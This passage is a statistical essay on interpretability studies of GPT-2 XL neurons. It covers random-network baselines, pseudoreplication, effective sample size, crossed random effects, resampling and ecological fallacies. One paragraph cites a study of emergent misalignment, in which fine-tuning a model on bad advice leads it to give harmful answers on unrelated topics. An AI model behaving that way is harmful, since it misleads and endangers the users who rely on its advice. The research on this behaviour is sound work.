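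If the embeddings were spread evenly across all 1,600 dimensions, this effect would make the 21 pairs with the highest activations only about 0.003 more similar than the 21 with the lowest, whereas the published difference in layer 0 is 0.053. But GPT-2 XL's embeddings are spread less evenly, and the effect would be larger if they varied mainly along a few dozen directions. Measuring the effect would require a version of GPT-2 XL with random weights.

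*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general test of this kind. A researcher applies the same analysis to the trained network and to many copies with random weights, then calculates the p-value as in step 6, with random networks in place of shuffles. The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple models trained to predict something from a network's activations.

In the first experiment, the probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of each layer of BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In the second experiment, the probes predicted parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Probes can do well on random networks because much of the information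 is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing probes only with guessing therefore overstates how much the trained layers contribute.

A third experiment, on the language model Pythia-160m, kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variation (R² of 0.45) using the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. By the final layers, the trained network did clearly better than the random ones, so training the layers had helped.

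Research on single units has found the same leakage from embeddings. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched individual dimensions of three language models for features, using a score on which 0.5 is chance. Models with random weights averaged 0.60 to 0.68, which the paper attributes to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random layers. The trained models averaged 0.76 to 0.84. Comparing their scores with 0.5 would overestimate what training contributed, although they did clearly better than the random models. Features counted as discoverable if they scored 0.75 or more, and none of 175 features qualified in random versions of Qwen and Gemma.

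The conclusions that a comparison with a randomised model can support depend on what the randomisation leaves intact. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia models. One version had random layers but trained embeddings, and another had random values throughout. In many settings, automatic explanations of the resulting features scored about as well as those for the trained model. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that "tea", for example, had no consistent representation.

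The trained model's features depended less on single tokens in later layers, whereas the random models' features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A measure that is high for both kinds of network can therefore miss a difference between them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to construct a comparison. For the GPT-2 XL studies, they would separate the following explanations:

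| Comparison | What it preserves | What a clear difference from the real result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Activations shuffled within each neuron | Core-tokens and embeddings | Activation is related to meaning within the list |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | Architecture and embeddings | Training the layers changed the relation |
| Random layers and random embeddings | Architecture | The relation depends on something the model learned |
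| Random rotation of a layer's activations | The information in the layer | The relation is specific to neurons and not shared by arbitrary mixtures of them |
| Partly trained network | Architecture and earlier training | The relation changed later in training |

The first row is a different kind of comparison from the second and third. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with human brain responses, calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing a trained model with them shows whether training improves on what the architecture, tokenizer and fitted probe achieve without it. Shuffling removes any relation between activation and similarity, but a random network may still contain a real one.

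Researchers can also randomise the method of analysis instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of their autoencoders at random values and trained the rest on a real model. The resulting features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for features from fully trained autoencoders. High scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. The GPT-2 XL studies had no trained tool of this kind, but a similar check would replace their five clusters with random groups of tokens.

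Trained and random networks can also differ in ways that distort a comparison. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, found that autoencoders for a random network scored higher on one measure than autoencoders for the trained network. The probes used in that measure started from a much lower accuracy on the random network, so the scores were not directly comparable. Activations in a random version of GPT-2 XL could also be much larger or smaller than in the trained version. That difference in scale would change the slope of similarity per unit of activation but not Spearman's rho.

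Each random network counts as one case in the test, however many neurons it has. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random networks. Using 6,400 neurons from a single random network is not a substitute, because those neurons share the same embeddings and, beyond layer 0, the same random layers below. With enough networks, a researcher could test whether the share of layer 0 neurons with a positive rho (74.45%) is higher than a network with random layers would produce.

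## How many independent observations does a layer contain?

The chi-square tests of layer 0 treat its 6,400 neurons as 6,400 independent observations. Observations are independent when the chance error in one doesn't help predict the chance error in another. Neurons in the same layer don't meet this condition, because they all receive the same input vector at each token and a single training run set all their weights. Researchers also record them on the same texts, take their core-tokens from the same vocabulary, and measure the similarity of those tokens with the same embeddings.

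Sharing becomes a problem when it biases the results for many neurons in the same direction. Suppose that rare words have unusually similar embeddings in GPT-2 XL, and that they also tend to rank near the top of core-token lists because their average activations are noisy when taken over few occurrences. Thousands of neurons would then show similarity rising with activation for a single reason unrelated to how neurons categorise words, and the chi-square test would treat them as thousands of independent observations.

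### Pseudoreplication

This error is called pseudoreplication, a term from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing for an effect with "an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". The error term is the estimate of how much the result would vary by chance.

In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher tests whether maple leaves decompose at different rates at depths of 1 and 10 metres in a lake by placing eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significant difference between the two sets of bags shows only that the two spots differ, because the bags don't measure how much decomposition varies between spots at the same depth. Hurlbert found this kind of error, called pseudoreplication, in 27% of 176 experimental studies, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

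*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) shows how large the error can be. In its example, a researcher takes two rats from a population with a mean of 50 and measures each rat ten times. A test of the true hypothesis that the mean is 50 gives a p-value of 0.00000027 and a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2 when it counts all 20 measurements. The same test on the two rats' averages gives a p-value of 0.287.

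The false alarm rate depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between the rats. This correlation was 0.83 in this example. Even a value of 0.30 raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 37% when a researcher compares two groups of ten measurements.

Lazic found clear pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Pseudoreplication remains common. In *Sounding the alarm on pseudoreplication*, an interview in The Transmitter, Constantinos Eleftheriou and Peter Kind discuss their survey of 645 mouse studies, which found that more than half had at least one affected figure. Eleftheriou added that this doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's results, since a strong effect can survive the correct analysis.

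### Neurons and tokens as two samples

Tokens and neurons are crossed, unlike measurements nested within rats. Psychologists know the crossed version of the problem well. In 1973, Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers test many people on a small set of words, treat only the people as a sample, and then draw conclusions about language in general.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the fallacy with two titles for the same imaginary brain-imaging paper. In one title, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. A test that counts only participants supports the narrower title. If "chair" is an unusual noun, every participant's data will reflect that, and recruiting more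 participants won't correct it.

Neurons in a layer correspond to the participants in a language experiment, and tokens correspond to the words. A test that counts only neurons supports a conclusion only about the tokens in the study. How misleading such tests can be depends on how much the words vary. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that tests counting only participants, or only words, could give at least ten times as many false positives as intended in extreme cases. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed brain-imaging data and found that the usual method inflated test statistics by 50% to 200% in most of the datasets.

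### The effective number of neurons

We can express the cost of dependence as a number of neurons. Give each neuron an outcome of 1 if its slope is positive and 0 if it isn't. Suppose that each outcome has variance σ² and that any two outcomes have a correlation of r. The sum of N outcomes then has a variance made up of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

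variance of the average = (σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

An average of independent outcomes has a variance of σ² divided by their number, so the effective sample size is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, notes that survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (N − 1)r Kish's design effect.

With r = 0.01, the design effect for 6,400 neurons is 64.99, so they count as about 98 independent observations. The result would be nearly the same if the layer consisted of 100 independent groups of 64 neurons, with identical outcomes within each group. Adding neurons would barely increase N_eff, which can never exceed 1/r, or 100 here. A correlation this small has a large effect because the layer has more than 20 million pairs of neurons.

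The table applies this to three published shares from layer 0. Each z is the number of standard errors between the observed share and the expected one, and a z above 1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level.

| Assumed r | Effective number of neurons | z, 79.59% positive slopes against 50% | z, 74.45% positive rhos against 50% | z, 80.72% with d above Q1 against 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,400 | 47.3 | 39.1 | 10.6 |
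| 0.001 | 865 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 98 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The share of positive slopes is so far from 50% that it remains significant until r reaches about 0.09. The 80.72% stops being significant when r is only 0.0044, and 75% was the wrong figure to compare it with anyway. With r = 0.01, a share of positive slopes would have to reach about 60% to be significant, instead of 51.2%.

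The Kruskal–Wallis test was significant in 21.46% of 2,194 neurons, against an expected 5%. With r = 0.01, those neurons count as about 96 independent observations, but the excess over 5% also remains significant (z = 7.4).

### Estimating r

The value of 0.01 is an assumption. Pichat and colleagues published one result per neuron from one layer at a time, and a single share doesn't show how much it would vary if someone repeated the study.

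The shared shuffle, which ranks every neuron's core-tokens by the same set of random numbers, offers one way to estimate r. After each shuffle, a researcher would record the share of neurons with a positive slope. If the neurons were independent, the share would vary between shuffles with a standard deviation of 0.625 percentage points. If it varied with a standard deviation of 5 points instead, its variance would be 64 times as large, and

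r = (64 − 1) / (6,400 − 1) ≈ 0.01

This estimate is probably too high, because the shared shuffle tends to overstate chance variation. It also covers only the dependence from tokens and embeddings. To include the effect of the texts, a researcher could run GPT-2 XL on 20 separate collections of text and repeat the analysis on each. A neuron's chance errors would be its deviations from its average over the 20 collections, and r would be the average correlation between neurons in those errors.

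The correlation between two neurons' *activations* is not a substitute for r. One neuron might respond to countries and another to drinks. Their activations would then be unrelated, but a quirk of the embeddings could still shift both slopes.

The value of r also depends on which statistic the researcher calculates for each neuron. If "milk" has unusually low similarity to other tokens, it lowers the average similarity in every neuron that has it as a core-token, which makes those averages more alike. But it makes the slope less positive when it ranks near the top of a neuron's list and more positive when it ranks near the bottom. If "milk" ranks high in some neurons and low in others, its effects on the slopes partly cancel, and r could be well below 0.01 for the slopes even if it is higher for the averages.

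### A model with separate neuron and token effects

A crossed random-effects model estimates the contributions of neurons and tokens from the same data. For neuron i and token j, it adds up the overall average, a neuron effect, a token effect and noise:

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + e_ij

The effects are "random" because the model treats the neurons and tokens as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each kind of effect varies.

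Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, break down reaction times from an invented dataset with two experimental conditions. The average in one condition is 522.2 milliseconds. The first participant is 26.2 milliseconds faster than average, responses to the first word are 28.3 milliseconds faster, and noise subtracts another 2.0 milliseconds. The result is 465.7 milliseconds, which appears in the data as 466.

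Suppose that N neurons all read the same T tokens. The average over the whole table then has this variance:

variance = σ_a²/N + σ_b²/T + σ_e²/(NT)

The noise is different in every cell, so averaging divides its variance by the number of cells. Each neuron effect is the same in all T of that neuron's cells, so the table contains only N separate neuron effects. Similarly, it contains only T separate token effects, so adding neurons leaves the term σ_b²/T unchanged.

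For an invented layer, let the standard deviation be 0.2 for neuron effects, 0.1 for token effects and 0.5 for noise:

| Neurons | Tokens | Standard error from the neurons alone | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0206 | 0.0229 |
| 6,400 | 100 | 0.0026 | 0.0103 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0100 |
| 6,400 | 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0027 |

The third column shows the result of averaging each neuron over its tokens and then treating the neuron averages as independent. It omits the token effects because an unusual set of tokens shifts all the neuron averages together without increasing the spread between them. The resulting z would be four times too large with 6,400 neurons and 100 tokens, and almost 50 times too large with a million neurons. Westfall and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where the exaggeration grew with the number of participants and shrank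 with the number of stimuli.

In this model, r comes from the token effects that neurons share. These effects give any two neurons' averages a covariance of σ_b²/T, and r is that covariance divided by the variance of one neuron's average. In the invented layer with 100 tokens, r is 0.0023, so the 6,400 neurons are equivalent to 400 independent ones.

The GPT-2 XL lists are less vulnerable than this layer because each neuron has its own core-tokens. If the 640,000 places on the lists were spread evenly over the vocabulary, the token variance in a layer average would be divided by 50,257 instead of 100. An uneven spread would lower that divisor, to about 3,900 if 1,000 popular types filled half of the places. Westfall and colleagues note that the ordinary participants-only analysis is correct in the limiting case where no two participants see the same stimuli.

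### Fitting the model

A researcher can fit the model with lme4, a package for the statistical language R, using one row of data for each combination of neuron and token:

activation ~ 1 + (1 | neuron) + (1 | token)

The first 1 is the overall average, and each bracket adds an adjustment for every neuron or every token. The output gives the overall average with its standard error and an estimate of each variance. Baayen and colleagues recommend testing whether each kind of adjustment improves the fit, so whether token effects matter is an empirical question.

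To study a trend, the researcher would add a predictor and let its slope differ between neurons. In the convergence tests, similarity would be the outcome and activation the predictor. But each similarity describes a pair of tokens, whereas standard packages such as lme4 are designed for rows with one neuron and one token each. Westfall and colleagues had a related problem, because each of their brain measurements reflected several stimuli. They solved it with a Bayesian model written in more flexible software.

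The cosine similarity between two embeddings doesn't depend on the neuron, so if "vanilla" and "Vanilla" are neighbours on thirty lists, the same number enters the data thirty times. A model of the convergence tests would therefore need an effect for each distinct pair as well as for each token.

Fitting all the neurons together also improves the estimates for individual neurons. The method is called partial pooling, and it moves each neuron's estimate towards the layer average:

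estimate = layer average + λ × (measured value − layer average)

The weight λ is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the measured ones. If the true rhos in layer 0 are normally distributed and the 99 pairs are independent, the published figures imply that λ is about 0.56. A neuron with a measured rho of 0.40 would then get an estimate of 0.27, and the typical error across the layer would fall from 0.10 to about 0.075. In the worst case for shared tokens, λ is 0.12 and the same neuron's estimate would be 0.14. The adjustment is larger for noisier measurements, so it counteracts the exaggeration from singling out the neurons with the strongest results.

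Partial pooling would be less suitable if half of the layer's neurons had a rho of 0.20 and the rest had a rho of 0, because it would pull the estimates for both groups towards 0.10, a value that no neuron in that layer has.

### Resampling neurons and tokens together

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data and recalculating the result. If a researcher resamples only the neurons and keeps all their tokens, the interval estimates how much the result would vary with other neurons on the same tokens. This resembles the cluster bootstrap, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes for data in which each person wrote several texts.

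For crossed data, *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) resamples rows and columns separately and doesn't require fitting a model. On a table of neurons and tokens it has these steps:

1. Draw as many neurons as the layer has, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw the tokens in the same way, independently of the neurons.
3. Count each cell as often as its neuron's draws multiplied by its token's draws.
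4. Recalculate the layer summary.
5. Repeat all of this 1,000 times or more and take the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval.

*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) uses participants and words to illustrate the third step. If a participant comes up twice and a word three times, every row with that participant and that word counts six times, so five such rows become thirty.

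According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no exact bootstrap exists for crossed random effects, but that resampling both factors overestimates the variance only mildly. The excess comes from the noise term. The number of times a given neuron or token is drawn has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, so its square averages about 2. The product of a neuron's count and a token's count then has a variance of about 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, which triples the noise term. In the invented layer with 6,400 neurons and 100 tokens, the noise is a small part of the total, so the standard error rises only from 0.0103 to 0.0104. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proved that resampling both factors gives valid intervals in large samples for averages and many other smooth summaries.

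Resampling tokens can pair a core-token with itself when successive core-tokens are compared. If "milk" were drawn twice, its two copies would be neighbours in activation with a similarity of exactly 1, and the resampled lists would contain many such pairs. A simple fix is to keep the original 99 pairs and weight each one by how many times its neuron and each of its two tokens were drawn.

### When researchers have measured every neuron

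One objection to all of these calculations is that Pichat and colleagues measured all 6,400 neurons in layer 0, not a sample of them. Survey statisticians who sample n members of a population of N multiply the variance by about 1 − n/N, which is zero when the survey includes everyone. On this view, 79.59% is the share of layer 0 neurons with a positive slope, so it has no standard error, and it is a mistake to ask how many independent neurons there are.

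The objection is correct for some conclusions. *Statistical inferences*, a guide for language researchers, distinguishes factors that a study can cover completely, such as a small set of semantic classes, from factors that it can only sample, such as words and speakers. Neurons belong to the first kind if the conclusion concerns only this layer. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Alberto Abadie and others showing that the right way to group observations depends on how researchers sampled them or assigned treatments, not just on whether they are correlated.

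What the researcher needs to specify is the population.

| The conclusion concerns | What would change in a repeat of the study | What to resample |
|---|---|---|
| This layer on this corpus | Nothing | Nothing |
| This layer on new text | Texts, average activations and core-tokens | Texts, with the neurons kept fixed |
| Layers from new training runs | Neurons, embeddings and core-tokens | Training runs |

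The share is exact for this layer on this corpus. A permutation test is still useful for checking whether an arbitrary pairing of activations with tokens would have produced so large a share, and it doesn't require a larger population of neurons.

For new text, the neuron term drops out of the variance formula but the token term stays. In the invented layer with 6,400 neurons and 100 tokens, this gives a standard error of 0.0100. The neurons-only figure of 0.0026 is wrong here because it includes variation between neurons and omits variation between tokens. The objection that the neurons are not a sample is correct, but the result is still uncertain because it depends on which tokens were used.

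For conclusions about new training runs, the whole layer counts as one observation. All the neurons in a run may share effects specific to that run, and the size of those effects can't be estimated from a single run, so the only remedy is to collect more runs. Didenko and colleagues warn that standard methods understate uncertainty when there are few clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

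The chi-square test with 6,400 neurons fits none of these three conclusions. It would be appropriate if researchers had drawn the neurons independently from a very large population, but training doesn't produce neurons that way.

A researcher may object that the hypothesis is about neurons, not training runs. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, discuss the same objection among biologists who treat pregnant rodents but want to draw conclusions about the offspring. They propose predicting results for the units of interest with a model that accounts for the grouping. The equivalent here would be to predict the slope of a neuron in a new layer, with uncertainty that includes the differences between layers.

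Schank dissents more radically in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem*, arguing that the concerns about dependence and mismatched populations both derive from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomisation and independence. Randomisation can justify a test without any sampling from a population, as in the permutation test on one corpus, but it does not justify extending the result to texts or training runs outside the data. Generalising still further, from one layer to how language models form categories, requires what *Research objectives* calls analytic inference, which depends on knowledge of the subject rather than on statistical theory.

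### Stating the unit of inference

Lin recommends that researchers fix the unit of analysis in advance and report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, does the first two of these in unusual detail. The paper studies why training a language model on bad advice about one topic can make it give harmful answers about others, and it attributes this to a small set of directions in the model's activations. Its unit of inference is the prompt, together with its paraphrases and every answer that the model generates to it. Two tables list how many rows of data each measurement has and how many distinct units they come from:

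| Measurement | Rows | Distinct prompts | Unit of the reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the first training step | 195 | 75 | prompt |
| Judged answers accompanying that measurement | 5,200 | 8 | prompt |
| Judged answers after interventions | 2,100 | 83 | prompt |
| Comparison of training on one and several topics | 134 | 52 | prompt |
| Attempts to remove the behaviour from a trained model | 195 | 75 | row |

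In the second row, treating the answers as independent would multiply the apparent sample by 650. Nadaf identifies the last row as an exception to the paper's own rule. One conclusion there is that a certain difference was too small to matter, which holds when the cases are 195 rows but not when they are 75 prompts.

Counting rows instead of prompts leaves the estimate exactly unchanged only when every prompt has the same number of rows. Nadaf writes that counting rows narrows the interval and leaves the estimate unchanged, but one contrast in the paper's data is −1,636,160 by rows and −1,593,247 by prompts, because prompts with more rows get more weight when rows are counted.

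Resampling prompts shows how a result might change with other prompts, but it treats the trained models as fixed. When a result compares models from separate training runs, Nadaf therefore also estimates the variation between runs with different random seeds.

The units in these tables are mostly prompts, and none are neurons. Some other recent work on neural networks explicitly addresses similar choices. *When Branch-Local Shunting Helps* (2026), a modelling study using recordings from mouse visual cortex, treats each mouse's recording as one biological unit and combines results from resampled neurons within each recording before comparing recordings. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) shows that treating 64 overlapping subsamples as independent pushes p-values far below 0.05, and instead reports effect sizes at a higher level of grouping.

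The closest example among studies of individual artificial neurons seems to be *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). It resamples the inputs many times, finds the concept that best explains a neuron each time, and keeps the concepts that come up often. This measures how much one neuron's explanation depends on the choice of inputs, but doesn't address the dependence between neurons.

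A table of units for the GPT-2 XL studies could look like this:

| Test | Cases counted | Neurons behind them | Token types behind them | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend within one neuron | 99 pairs | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Share of positive slopes in layer 0 | 6,400 neurons | 6,400 | at most 50,257 | 1 |
| Pairs of unusually low similarity in layer 0 | 1,057 pairs | at most 1,057 | at most 2,114 | 1 |
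| "Global-level" test of shared core-tokens | up to 6.4 million combinations | 6,400 | at most 50,257 | 1 |

The last row has the widest gap between cases and neurons, with up to 1,000 combinations per neuron. If all the combinations from one neuron gave the same answer, treating them as independent would make z about 32 times too large, even if the neurons were independent of each other.

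## When does a finding at one level fail at the other?

In layer 0 of GPT-2 XL, the average slope of similarity on activation is positive, but about 1,306 of the 6,400 neurons have a zero or negative slope. Assuming from this average that every neuron has a positive slope would be wrong for about a fifth of them. Social scientists call this mistake, drawing conclusions about individual members from group data, the ecological fallacy. The reverse mistake, drawing conclusions about groups from data on their members, is the atomistic fallacy. A larger sample prevents neither, because an estimate can be accurate at one level and wrong at the other.

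### Groups and members in a census

The best-known demonstration is Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 US census. Robinson correlated illiteracy with being Black and with being foreign-born, first among 97 million people aged ten and over, then among areas, using the percentage of each area's residents who were illiterate, Black or foreign-born.

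| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy changes sign when the unit changes from people to areas. About 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the country, but areas with more immigrants had less illiteracy. This can happen because immigrants tended to live where the native-born population was unusually literate.

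An area's percentages don't show how two traits are related among its residents. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents. Only 4,000 people were in both groups, but the totals would have been the same if every Black resident had been illiterate, or if none had. Similarly, a neuron's average activation and average similarity don't show whether similarity rises or falls along its list of core-tokens.

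For race, the sign stays the same, but the correlation is more than four times as high for regions as for individuals. Averaging removes much of the variation between individuals, so the averages lie closer to a line. Averaging within neurons can raise a correlation in the same way. Suppose that all 99 pairs in each neuron had the same activation, and that the correlation between activation and similarity was 0.20 across all the pairs in the layer. If the rest of the variation in similarity were independent from pair to pair, the correlation across neuron averages would be 0.90, but the slope would not change.

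### Slopes within and between neurons

The sign of a slope can depend on the level, as in this invented example of three neurons with three pairs of tokens each. Each activation is measured on the pair's first token, as in the convergence tests.

| Neuron | Activations | Similarities | Average activation | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| E | 4, 5, 6 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 |
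| F | 7, 8, 9 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 8 | 0.8 |

Similarity falls as activation rises inside every neuron, but the neurons with higher average activations have higher average similarities. The covariance of activation and similarity combines both patterns. With x for activation, y for similarity, i for the neuron and j for the pair, it splits exactly into two parts:

Σ(x_ij − x̄)(y_ij − ȳ) = Σ(x_ij − x̄_i)(y_ij − ȳ_i) + Σ n_i (x̄_i − x̄)(ȳ_i − ȳ)

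The left side is the total covariance multiplied by the number of pairs. The first sum on the right uses only each pair's distance from its own neuron's averages, and the second uses only the neuron averages, weighted by the number of pairs, n_i. For the nine pairs, the equation reads 3.0 = −0.6 + 3.6. The squared distances in activation split in the same way, as 60 = 6 + 54. Dividing each covariance term by the matching squared distances gives three slopes:

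| Slope | Calculation | Result | Question it is suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within neurons | −0.6 / 6 | −0.1 | Are a neuron's more activated pairs more similar than its other pairs? |
| Between neurons | 3.6 / 54 | +0.067 | Do neurons with higher average activations have more similar core-tokens? |
| Pooled | 3.0 / 60 | +0.05 | What similarity should we expect if we know a pair's activation but not its neuron? |

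Concluding from the neuron averages alone that similarity rises with activation inside neurons would be an ecological fallacy. Concluding from the falling trend in D, E and F that neurons with higher activations have less similar core-tokens would be an atomistic fallacy.

The pooled slope is a weighted average of the other two, with weights of 54/60 for the slope between neurons and 6/60 for the slope within them. The weights depend on how far apart the neurons' average activations are. If those averages were 1 unit apart instead of 3, the pooled slope would change sign, to −0.017, even if the slopes within and between neurons stayed the same.

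Robinson derived the corresponding equation for correlations, which we can rearrange as

r = η_x η_y r_between + √(1 − η_x²) √(1 − η_y²) r_within

where η_x² and η_y² are the shares of the variance in x and y that lie between groups. For the three neurons, these shares are 0.9 and 0.8, the correlation is 1 between neurons and −1 within them, and the total is 0.85 − 0.14 = 0.71.

The convergence tests avoid this confusion in their main results because they calculate a slope, a rho or a delta within each neuron before counting neurons. Their count of unusually dissimilar pairs in each quarter of the activation range is harder to classify, because the study doesn't specify whether the quarters were set separately for each neuron or once for the whole layer. If they were set for each neuron, the count reflects trends within neurons. If they were set for the whole layer, neurons with generally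 high activations would supply most of the top quarter, and the count would mix trends within neurons with trends across them.

A researcher can estimate both slopes in one regression by replacing activation with two predictors, the neuron's average activation and the difference between its activation on each token and that average. If the two coefficients are about equal, the same slope holds at both levels.

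### One neuron presented as typical

Papers on neurons often illustrate a result with a plot of a single neuron. Pichat and colleagues plot neuron 0 of layer 1, whose fitted line rises slightly. In that layer, 85.23% of slopes were positive, so a plot of any of about 945 other neurons would have shown a flat or falling line.

Neuron 0 is a reasonable choice if the researchers picked it before looking at the result. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two neurons together with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged, so the first neuron is as good as a random one. But a random neuron would have a positive slope about half the time even if activation had nothing to do with similarity, so one neuron's positive slope is very weak evidence about the layer.

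Choosing the neuron because of its result is worse. If no neuron in a layer had any trend, and the neurons and pairs were independent, the highest of 6,400 measured rhos would still be about 0.37. A plot of that neuron would look like good evidence of convergence.

A few more neurons help considerably if the researcher draws them at random. If at most half of a layer's neurons have some property, the probability that five random neurons all have it is at most about 3%. This assumes that the researcher can identify the property without error, which is not possible with a noisy slope from 99 pairs. Where results exist for the whole layer, a better illustration would show the neurons at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the slope, so that readers see a weak or negative case as well as a strong one.

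### Why an averaged curve may describe no neuron

Pichat and colleagues also averaged the similarity of successive core-tokens across all neurons at each activation rank. The curve rises very slowly over the 40 lowest ranks, faster over the next 40 and steeply over the last 20. It reaches 0.48 in layer 0 and 0.55 in layer 1. This is the graph behind their case for an exponential curve, which they write as

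y = a + exp(x/b + c)

where y is similarity, x is activation, and a, b and c are constants.

A single neuron looks nothing like this curve. Its similarities run from 0.06 to 0.82 in an average layer 0 neuron, a range several times larger than the rise in the averaged curve. Behind that scatter there may be a smooth rise in every neuron, but averaging can also produce a smooth rise from sudden jumps. Take an invented layer in which each neuron has a similarity of 0.36 up to some rank and 0.48 from then on:

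| Activation rank, from the lowest | Neurons that have jumped | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 0.364 |
| 40 | 6% | 0.367 |
| 60 | 10% | 0.372 |
| 80 | 20% | 0.384 |
| 90 | 45% | 0.414 |
| 99 | 100% | 0.480 |

The averages rise slowly and then steeply, although no neuron in the layer ever has a similarity between 0.36 and 0.48. If the percentages change evenly between the ranks shown, the average similarity is 0.38 for the whole layer, 0.36 for its 21 lowest pairs and 0.42 for its 21 highest. The published averages for layer 0 are nearly the same (0.38, 0.364 and 0.417), so they don't rule out jumps of this kind.

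Psychologists have long known this problem because they often average learning curves over people or animals. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015), the psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that infinitely many different individual curves could produce the same average curve. Smith and Ell simulated 50 learners who each jumped from about 50% correct to nearly 100%, at different points in a long task. The average rose gradually, although no individual learner improved that way. Real people who had to discover a rule for sorting images behaved much like the simulated learners, improving by about 40 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, similarly found that curves made of several connected pieces fitted 25,280 individual learning curves better than the single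 smooth law seen in averages.

Estes also worked out when averaging preserves the shape of a curve. In Anderson and Tweney's version, the average has the same shape as the individual curves if all second and higher derivatives of the function with respect to its parameters are zero. A straight line, y = A + Bx, meets this condition. The average of 6,400 lines is a line with their average slope, so the published slope of 0.06 legitimately summarizes the fitted lines in layer 0.

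An exponential curve does not meet the condition. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* shows that the average of exponential learning curves is exactly exponential only if everyone learns at the same rate. In the equation for similarity, this means that the neurons could differ in a and c but would all need the same b. Suppose that b is 5 in one neuron and 20 in another, and that the exponential parts of their curves reach the same height at the top. The first then grows at a constant relative rate of 20% per unit of x, and the second at 5%. Their average grows at 12.5% per unit at the top but only about 5% per unit 40 units lower, so it isn't exponential.

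The distortion may be small in practice. When Anderson and Tweney averaged 20 simulated forgetting curves with randomly varying rates, an exponential still fitted the average better than a power function in 95% of their experiments. But when they added noise to each measurement and kept scores from falling below zero, the power function fitted better in up to 97% of experiments, even though every underlying curve was exponential.

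The GPT-2 XL curve is also harder to interpret because its horizontal axis is rank, whereas x in the equation is activation. Suppose that five tokens with consecutive ranks have activations of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8 and 3.0, and that similarity rises by exactly 0.06 per unit of activation. Similarity then rises by 0.006, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.072 from one rank to the next. A plot against rank would curve steeply upwards even though similarity is linear in activation.

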